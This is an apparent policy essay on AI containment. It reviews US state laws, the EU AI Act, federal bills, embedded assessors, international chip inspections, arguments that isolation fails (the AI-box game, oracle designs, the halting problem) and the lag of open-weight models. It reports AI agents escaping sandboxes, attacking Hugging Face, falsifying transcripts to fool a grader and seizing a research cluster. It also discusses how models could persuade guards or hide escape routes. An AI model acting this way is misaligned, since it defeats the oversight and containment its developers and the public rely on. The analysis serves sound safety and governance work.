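> Once a covered model can run code, no machine that executes its output may have a path to any system outside the developer's control, except over a link listed in a register that the regulator can inspect. This rule covers both direct paths and paths through another service or a contractor. The developer must report any outside contact that does not use a listed link within 72 hours of detecting it, whether or not it caused harm.

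This wording sets the required result and leaves the engineering to the developer. A law that listed approved technologies could soon be out of date. One written in early 2026 might well have approved ordinary containers, which Mythos Preview could escape by that spring.

### What existing laws require

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely resembles it and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The main duties in all three fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

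| Law | Does it reach models used only inside the company? | Isolation, or a plan? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | A published plan, which the developer must follow | 15 days from discovery | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | The same, from 2028 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Every year from 2028 |
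| EU AI Act | Unclear if the model never goes on the market | Risk mitigation and cybersecurity, with no explicit isolation | "Without undue delay" | Not among the four main duties |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws require a developer to publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. SB 53 applies to a company once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, and compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

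Other duties apply only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. For example, the developer must then publish a transparency report, unless it gives the model to a third party mainly for evaluation. A developer could therefore use a model internally and have contractors test it indefinitely without publishing a report.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring containment in a line on "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", but that line covers securing the weights, not containing the model. New York's wording is slightly stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, but the list of subjects is the same.

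A published plan still has some legal force. If a developer promises in its framework to train models offline and then doesn't, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. These are small sums for a frontier company, and $1 million would pay for less than four days of monitoring at the illustrative lab in the previous section. Penalizing broken promises also encourages developers to promise less and write vaguer plans.

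*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), sets out the case for leaving the design to companies. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and a government that acts too early may lock in a bad policy. California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws while public bodies verify what companies claim. The case for leaving design to companies is a reasonable argument against a detailed technical code, but a weaker one against a rule that prescribes only the result. The report also concludes that California needs stronger evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

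### Would the July breach have been reportable?

The definition of an incident is the weakest part of the state laws for this purpose. California, New York and Illinois all use the term "critical safety incident", which covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if somebody dies or is injured;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
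- a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. Agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, not people. OpenAI could argue that this didn't deceive the developer. A regulator could answer that the grader was one of the developer's controls, but would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had increased.

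The cases at Irregular are further from the definition, because Anthropic's models reached real companies through a connection that somebody had left open and did not have to deceive Anthropic. A developer would probably not have to report such an intrusion to the state under any of the three laws.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell whether either company also reported to California, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without names.

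A short reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much in July, because it runs only from when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the incident at Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this the next day, well within 72 hours, but the agents had been on the internet since 8 July. A duty to monitor, or to report unexplained outside connections, would address the delay in discovery.

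### The Illinois audit

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with experience in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

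The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes and copies, much as in the reading rooms that Volkov and colleagues proposed.

The audit measures compliance with the law and the developer's own framework. If the developer hasn't promised isolation in that framework, an auditor can find full compliance even though the company's agents have open internet access. The act also gives the auditor a right to materials but no express right to test the network. In OpenAI's case, documents written before July would have described a package service that agents could use only to install software.

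### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act, which Prighter's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A regulator could argue that a model able to break out of its test environment is a risk from development, and that isolation is the way to reduce it.

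That argument may fail for a model that never goes on sale. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On one reading, a company that sells a model is accountable for the risks it took while developing it, but the act does not cover a research model that the company only uses internally.

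A voluntary Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that companies that sign the code agree to track and report serious incidents throughout the model's life, and can use the code to demonstrate compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. But Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents or autonomous tool use.

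### Proposals in the US Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the breach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require a way to shut down the most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Fines would reach $2 million a day for lacking a shutdown mechanism and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

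The fines are large enough to matter, but a shutdown order can work only after someone identifies the model to shut down. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, and most of the attack was already over. The bill would be more useful in a long intrusion whose source is known.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should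 run the safety tests.

A power to block releases, like the June order on foreign users, limits who can access a model and wouldn't affect what an unreleased model can reach. The draft would also override state AI laws, so depending on the final wording, it could replace state duties on internal models with a power that applies only at release. The duty of care might fill that gap if it covers development, but the negotiators reportedly want it to address product design.

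In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would not need to contain systems they were forbidden to build, but the law would have to define the forbidden traits precisely. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

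None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the bill's sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### An inquiry by invitation

There is no public inspectorate, so outsiders who examine containment negotiate the terms with the developer. The most detailed example is the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues into the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six after OpenAI invited them back twice. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for their analysis.

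OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered the agents' identity, instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The period excluded the agents' escapes in May and their takeover of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July.

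The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model. To check whether the data was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The board's records also came from OpenAI, so this check could reveal missing transcripts but couldn't reveal whether an entire message board had been left out.

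OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of the inquiry and state whether the redactions mattered. They reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text, one of which concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. This right to comment is a good safeguard because readers at least learn that something is missing, though they must trust the investigators' judgement of its importance.

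The investigators used AI agents to read most of the 1,300 transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators warn that they can't rule out that it misled them. A competitor's model would have been a useful second check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with it.

The investigators consider the exercise an excellent precedent, and it did produce findings that OpenAI's first statement lacked. But its scope was too narrow for a check on containment, because it covered how the agents behaved inside a boundary that had failed and left OpenAI to judge whether the new boundary was any better. An evaluator that needs an invitation for the next inquiry also has a reason not to press too hard for a wider scope.

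### Embedded assessors

Assessors who are already inside a company don't have to negotiate access after each incident. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

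OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI systems, and with Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay is sensible if a report would reveal a hole that engineers haven't closed, but it would be harder to justify once the hole is closed and an affected outsider still doesn't know about it.

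Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank examiner works for a public body with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. The Illinois auditor will have a legal right to be at the company but will see less of it. A law could combine METR's access with legal authority by giving resident assessors the right to try connections from inside a sandbox without notice, and requiring them to tell the state about any open path they find.

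Assessors also depend on staff to speak frankly. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

### Verification between rival states

National rules don't bind foreign competitors, and a government may refuse to isolate its models unless it can confirm that its rivals do the same. One idea is to confine the most capable models to a few known data centres that each side can inspect.

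*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a detailed version led by the United States and China. It aims to stop development, but its inspections would also serve to contain finished models. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

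The plan controls chips because they are easier to find than weights. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised processors, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use a lot of electricity. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, then track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that report what each chip is doing.

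Confining chips doesn't fully confine weights. The 1-terabyte model from the earlier example fits on a portable drive, and inspectors who find a copy in the declared building can't show that no other copy exists. Running a hidden copy wouldn't require a large data centre, because sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, enough to load that model on hardware that the agreement would leave unmonitored. The limit could prevent a secret frontier training run and still let somebody run a stolen model. Inspections also can't recover weights that developers have already published.

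The state of a network is just as hard to verify. Inspectors could count the cables leaving a building and seal a device that caps outgoing traffic, without reading the model's weights. But the host could add a connection after the inspectors left, so they would have to stay or rely on seals that reveal tampering. They would also need to know what the links inside the building connect to, which OpenAI's own engineers failed to work out in July.

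Inspection can weaken containment. The SL5 draft keeps uncleared people away from the weights or has staff escort them, but this plan would bring a rival's inspectors into a country's most sensitive buildings. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. As training methods improve, the same number of chips produces a more capable model, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits and searching for smaller sites.

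## Whether isolation can hold against more capable models

An inspector can confirm that a barrier is in place, but this gives little assurance if a capable enough model could get past any barrier. Some writers argue that it could. Their four main arguments do not depend on the careless settings and overlooked services of 2026.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human guard | Somebody who can release the model also talks to it. A capable enough model can persuade anyone. | The model talks its way out. | Give nobody who talks to the model the power to release it. |
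| Usefulness | People act on useful answers. Whoever writes an answer can use it to steer them. | Only a useless model has no influence outside. | Ask narrow questions whose answers people can check. |
| Computability | Containing a program requires knowing whether it will do harm. No procedure can work this out for every program. | Nobody can guarantee containment. | A barrier that blocks everything doesn't need to tell harmful from harmless. |
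| Growing skill | Every boundary has flaws that its builders missed. Better models find more of them. | Some future model finds a way out. | Defenders can use models to find the flaws first, and can remove links altogether. |

### The human guard

Suppose a developer seals a model inside its hardware and lets it communicate only by text with one operator. The containment then holds only as long as the operator refuses to release the model. In 2002 Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a mind far beyond human level could persuade the operator to let it out. His opponents answered that they could keep saying no, so he offered to play them in a game called the AI-box experiment.

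Two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none. Yudkowsky played the AI in five games:

| Game | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed | Let out |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky would pay $20 if he failed | Let out |
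| Third | Carl Shulman | Reportedly thousands of dollars, payable by the gatekeeper on giving in | Let out |
| Fourth | Russell Wallace | The same | Kept in |
| Fifth | D. Alex | The same | Kept in |

The players agreed to reveal only the outcomes, and the transcripts remain unpublished. Yudkowsky's reason was that readers would insist the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them. This is a fair point, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether a real model could have used the same argument. An argument that works only because both players know they are in a game would not help a real model.

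The games refute the claim that a person who has firmly decided to say no will always keep saying it, but they can't show how often a guard would give in. Even if the five gatekeepers were a random sample of people, three releases out of five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were far from random, because Yudkowsky chose to play the early games only against people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

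Both of Yudkowsky's defeats as the boxed AI came when the gatekeeper had serious money to lose. Shulman, who let him out despite the higher stakes, later said he had tried not to care about the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. Shulman doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. A guard at an AI company would have such a motive, but might also have a stronger reason to give in, since an actual model could offer a real medical breakthrough.

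Other people have played the AI box game since, with mixed results. One person who played the AI reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the gatekeeper won, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one that the AI player won.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote after his second game make the gatekeeper's job harder than it should be in reality. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and can't consult colleagues. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead without giving them that time. If the gatekeeper wants to test a cure the AI has offered, the AI player makes up the results. A commenter on the first of those later games pointed out that a real gatekeeper could sleep on the decision and ask other people.

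In another respect, the rules favour the gatekeeper. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly sets it free, so tricks don't count. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine, or gives the AI a connection that can only request web pages, has still won. In a real laboratory, either would be a serious failure of containment.

Requiring several people to agree is a good defence against a mediocre persuader but a poor one against an excellent persuader. Guillotine, the design described earlier, needs five of seven administrators to relax its isolation. If a model has a 10% chance of persuading each administrator, it persuades at least five about once in 5,700 attempts. If it has a 60% chance with each, which was Yudkowsky's success rate, it succeeds 42% of the time. Both figures assume that each administrator is persuaded independently, which is generous because an argument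 that works on one engineer may well work on the next.

Isolation is safer when the people who talk to the model are not the people who can change the boundary. A researcher who becomes convinced that the model deserves its freedom would then have to persuade a network engineer who has never spoken to it. The researcher would have only human powers of persuasion, and although the model could supply arguments, it could not adapt them to the engineer's replies. If the change also took several days of visible construction work, colleagues would have time to object.

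The chance that a model persuades a guard also grows with the number of conversations. If each conversation is an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. A developer can lower this risk by limiting how often staff with any power over the boundary talk to the model, and ideally those staff would never talk to it.

### Useful answers

A model that can't persuade anyone to release it may still affect the outside world through its ordinary answers. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied an "Oracle AI", a model restricted to answering questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

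Isolation can't remove all of a useful model's influence. An answer is useful only if somebody acts on it, and a model that chooses what to write has some choice over what that person does. But this doesn't mean that every useful answer gives the model enough influence to do harm, because answers differ in how much choice they leave the model.

Suppose someone asks a model for the prime factors of a very large number. Finding them may be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them together. Only one answer is correct, apart from the order of the factors, so the model can refuse to answer but can't steer the reader by choosing among several correct answers. Separately, the user should still ask why the factors are wanted, since they might break somebody's encryption.

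A computer program is harder to control because thousands of different programs might pass the same tests, and some could contain a hidden fault. Advice on company strategy leaves the model even more freedom. The user therefore needs to limit how many answers could pass the check, as well as checking the answer itself.

Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposes two designs for narrow questions. In one, the model picks from a short list of possible answers. The other, the "counterfactual oracle", tries to remove the model's reason to manipulate anyone. Suppose an airport wants to know how many passengers it will have next month:

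1. The model writes a prediction, which a computer seals.
2. The computer makes a random draw. In, say, 1 case out of 100, nobody may read the prediction.
3. In that case, an automatic grader waits for the real figure and rewards the model for accuracy.
4. In the other 99 cases, staff read the prediction, but the model gets no reward whatever happens.

A model that optimises only for reward should write its answer as if nobody will read it, because it earns no reward when somebody does. It therefore gains nothing by choosing a number that would change the airport's behaviour.

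This design works only for questions that a grader can eventually settle. The model also predicts what will happen if nobody sees its prediction, so the prediction may be wrong once someone acts on it, for example if an airport hires extra staff. The most important limitation is that the design assumes the model has the aims its training was meant to produce. Training rewards certain behaviour, but the model may have picked up other aims and could still use its answers to pursue them.

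Independent review doesn't require assuming anything about the model's aims. A developer can put the same question to a second model that hasn't seen the first answer, and release the answer only if the two match. A reviewer can also rewrite a program from a short description, so that the original code never reaches the user. Reviewers are a weaker safeguard if they read the model's own explanation, because it may persuade them as easily as it would the user. Two models from the same developer may also make the same mistakes.

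These replies leave room for a useful form of containment, but not one that would satisfy most customers. People mostly want programs, plans and research, and these requests give a model a lot of choice in how to answer. The argument from usefulness therefore doesn't show that isolation must fail, but it does show that a developer must give up the most open-ended questions to get stronger isolation.

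### The halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that limits inherent in computing make it impossible in principle to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than the best human minds.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

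Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a harm checker exists. For any program and input, it always finishes, and it always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and an input for it. Nobody needs to know whether T will stop.
3. Write a second program that runs T in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
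4. The second program causes harm if T stops, and never does if T runs for ever.
5. Give the second program to the harm checker. Its verdict reveals whether T stops.
6. The same trick works for every T, so the harm checker solves the halting problem. That is impossible, so the harm checker can't exist.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion about containment depends on an unusual definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. This describes a perfect filter. An air gap, by contrast, blocks both a harmless weather forecast and an attack on a power station, so nobody has to predict which one the model would send.

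The proof even relies on isolation, because its third step requires that T do no harm while it runs, whatever it computes. Otherwise, the harm checker's verdict could not be used to determine whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in the proof, is isolated from the external world. They object to complete physical isolation, for example in a Faraday cage that blocks radio signals, because it would mean giving up the enormous benefits of superintelligence. This objection is a version of the argument from usefulness and does not depend on the computability result.

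The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so a checker can also avoid it by accepting mistakes in one direction. For instance, it could reject every program that it can't prove safe within an hour. It would reject many harmless programs, but if its proofs were sound, it would never approve a harmful one.

A less helpful reply is that real computers have finite memory, so in theory a checker could follow one through all its possible states and see whether it ever stops. But 300 bits of memory allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check a laptop this way, let alone an AI system.

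Even if no method works for every program, it may also be possible to settle particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, about 40 of the programs with five internal states had resisted all attempts to prove whether they stop. In 2024, researchers settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof that worked through the different kinds of program.

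Mathematicians can similarly prove that a particular piece of software obeys a given rule. Alfonseca and colleagues respond that this works only for highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence would be a general-purpose program with the state of the world as its input. This is a good objection to proving that the model itself is safe, but a poor one to proving something about the boundary, which can be small and simple. Moon and Varshney's proof, described at the start, covers a software layer of this kind and holds for any output from the model.

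The theorem matters more when a developer wants the model to act on outside systems. Both a filter on live internet access and Guillotine's hypervisor at its most permissive level have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Neither can be right in every possible case, so the developer has to choose between blocking some harmless requests and letting some harmful ones through. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people run billions of ordinary programs without any formal guarantee of safety or terrible results, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. Attackers can study a filter, which is a good reason to share that doubt.

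### Growing skill

The argument with the most evidence behind it is that better models are better at breaking out, as the escape rates on SandboxEscapeBench suggest. It also appears to have support from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, who rate several arguments that a developer might use to justify an AI system's safety. Isolation gets a weak rating for scalability. But "scalability" has a special meaning there, as the definitions show:

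| Rating | What it measures | What "strong" means | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicality | How close the argument is to being usable | A frontier company could do the work within a year, without fundamental research | Strong |
| Maximum strength | How much confidence the argument could give | It could bring catastrophic risk below acceptable levels by itself | Strong |
| Scalability | The most useful AI systems to which the argument could apply | It would work for systems whose output people can't reliably evaluate | Weak |

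Clymer and colleagues rate the scalability of isolation "weak" in one place and "moderate" in another, but their explanation fits only "weak". To earn a "moderate" rating, an argument must apply to AI systems that automate at least half of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. They think isolated systems can't automate that much because most of these tasks require interaction with the world. The low rating therefore reflects the limited usefulness of isolated systems and doesn't mean that a stronger model would escape.

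The high rating for maximum strength also needs careful interpretation because it describes the best case. An argument from isolation requires showing, first, that the model can affect the world only through a few intended channels, such as conversations with a few trusted developers behind an air gap, and second, that it can't cause an unacceptable outcome through those channels. A developer might establish the first by inspection, but the second depends on what the model can do, so it needs new evidence whenever the model improves.

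Clymer and colleagues describe models' growing skill as a problem for every method that relies on restricting a model. Such methods might fail in two ways. A model might show that it can evade even the best practical restrictions. Or the developer might be unable to show that its red team is as good as the model at finding escape plans, in which case the red team's failure to find one would be weak evidence that the restrictions work.

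Clymer and colleagues also list some advantages for the red team. Its members know how the defences work, can try again after each failure and can use AI themselves. A model that does superhuman work may not be able to use all of its computing power to plan an escape, because it also has to do the work. Clymer and colleagues aren't sure how far this last point extends.

Defenders also have the advantage of being able to repair the flaws they find. Suppose a boundary has 50 flaws, and each search by a capable model has a 10% chance of finding any particular one. If the developer runs 50 independent searches and repairs everything they turn up, about 0.26 flaws remain on average. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's red-teaming in October both used models this way.

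The calculation is far too optimistic if the next model can find flaws that today's models can't. If five such flaws exist, all five will remain after 50 searches with today's models, or even 5,000. Defenders could use the new model itself as the tester, but a model trying to get out would have a reason to hide its best discoveries. Clymer and colleagues suggest extra training on a task to reveal hidden abilities, but warn that a sufficiently advanced model might be able to resist this training.

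The best reply to the argument that models will escape isolation as they get better at hacking is that a connection can be removed entirely. A firewall may contain an undiscovered flaw, which a more capable model is more likely to find. If the cable is removed, the model can't send data along that route however skilled it is, so the defence doesn't depend on an estimate of how capable the next model will be.

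Disconnecting a model from external networks closes only that route. Others may remain, such as a forgotten wireless card, electromagnetic signals, or the staff who carry files in and answers out. Because disconnection leaves a capable model with fewer software flaws to exploit, its best remaining route is probably through people, where persuasion is more useful than hacking.

The reply also applies better to a finished model in a sealed building, like the one at Los Alamos, than to OpenAI's training cluster. As long as the cluster has outside links, a more capable model has software it can attack, and OpenAI has to find the flaws in that software before the model does.

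## Whether containment buys useful time or only delays the problem

Isolation that will eventually fail can still be worthwhile if people use the time before it fails. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy took this view in 2017, describing containment as a temporary measure until researchers could build in sturdier safety properties. How well this works depends on how much time a developer gets and whether anything becomes safer in the meantime.

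### The case for buying time

A developer knows least about a model when it is new. If the model misbehaves in isolation, the developer can stop it, read the records and retrain it. Once the model is connected, its misbehavior involves other people's systems, and the developer may be unable to repair the damage. Isolating a harmless model is a smaller mistake, because the developer can connect it later. This is a reason to start with isolation and relax it as evidence comes in, even if the developer thinks the model is probably safe.

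OpenAI used the time roughly this way in August 2026. While its largest run was on hold, it trained smaller models and tested their behaviour to gather more evidence of alignment before continuing. It also began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. For example, it worked on making the systems that score a model's behaviour discourage unsafe actions more reliably, and it trained models to be more honest about what they had done. OpenAI's post doesn't report the results of this work, so it shows only that a pause leaves room for alignment research.

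Some repairs remain useful after the isolation ends because other organisations use the same software. Constantin reports that OpenAI's red-teaming in October led it to send fixes to the Linux kernel and to Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby, three open-source projects for running containers.

OpenAI presents offline training as a temporary rule that it intends to keep until better safeguards are in place. It bases the rule on the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems, and internet infrastructure security. OpenAI appears to have set no date or test score for lifting it, so the company itself will decide when the safeguards are good enough.

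Waiting will not necessarily bring that day closer. Internet security depends on thousands of organisations that OpenAI doesn't control. Monitoring has so far become harder for OpenAI, because newer models show less of their reasoning.

The best independent argument for buying time comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the strongest closed models have some months to find and fix flaws before open-weight models offer the same skills to anyone, without safeguards.

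This argument favors restricting who can use a model over isolating it, since defenders gain nothing from a model they can't use. But it also supports isolation if the developer searches for flaws itself and shares what it finds, as OpenAI did with its repairs to the Linux kernel.

### The case that it only delays

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, called concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra argued that agents will be much more capable in six months, and that if they have the same motives as the agents in July, they will try their hardest to find holes. Cotra wants researchers to work out how to train models with no motive to cheat on tests, and wants minimum standards for every developer.

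Cotra objects to relying on isolation alone. A barrier that holds for six months is still useful if researchers use that time to work on the model's motives. If they only strengthen the barrier, they will face the same problem with the next model, which will be better at getting out.

Forecasts from inside OpenAI make the problem look more urgent. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects people alive today to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in a newsletter commentary of the same title, quotes a further passage in which Pachocki writes of a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. Pachocki thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones. If he is right, a developer will have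 to repeat the work of isolating and studying a model for each generation, with less time to do it.

Delaying a developer's largest training run can also make the eventual jump in capability bigger than it would have been, because chip makers keep delivering processors and researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. The developer can reduce this problem by scaling up in smaller steps after the pause.

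Containment may buy a developer little time if its rivals keep advancing. AISI reports that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had measured, both in April 2026. Both companies limited what the public could do with these models, but they made these jumps in the same month, so a developer that hopes for a six-month lead may not get one.

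A rival that keeps its model's weights private can choose to isolate the model too, and governments could require this if they found a way to check compliance, but nobody can isolate a model once its developer has published the weights.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Measurements of the lag in 2026 range from about two months to about seven, partly because they measure different things.

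*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a general index of ability. It measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had replaced it. Since the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, the lag at release is the better figure for a developer that wants to know how long its lead will last.

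Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a different general index and averages over several months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures how long a task the models can handle, based on the time a person would need to do it.

Cyber skill matters most for containment, and the lag seems somewhat longer there. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.2's successor with the leading closed models.

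| What the test measures | Date | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Raschka) | November 2026 | 64 days at release |
| General ability, best US open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 175 days at release |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
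| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Cyber skill overall (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. Figures from Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also show open models catching up. The length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would disappear in about 11 months. This extrapolation is shaky because a developer can often catch up by studying what the leader has already done, but doing so does not help it overtake the leader. In Raschka's figures for major releases since 2024, the gap varies between about two and six months, with no clear trend.

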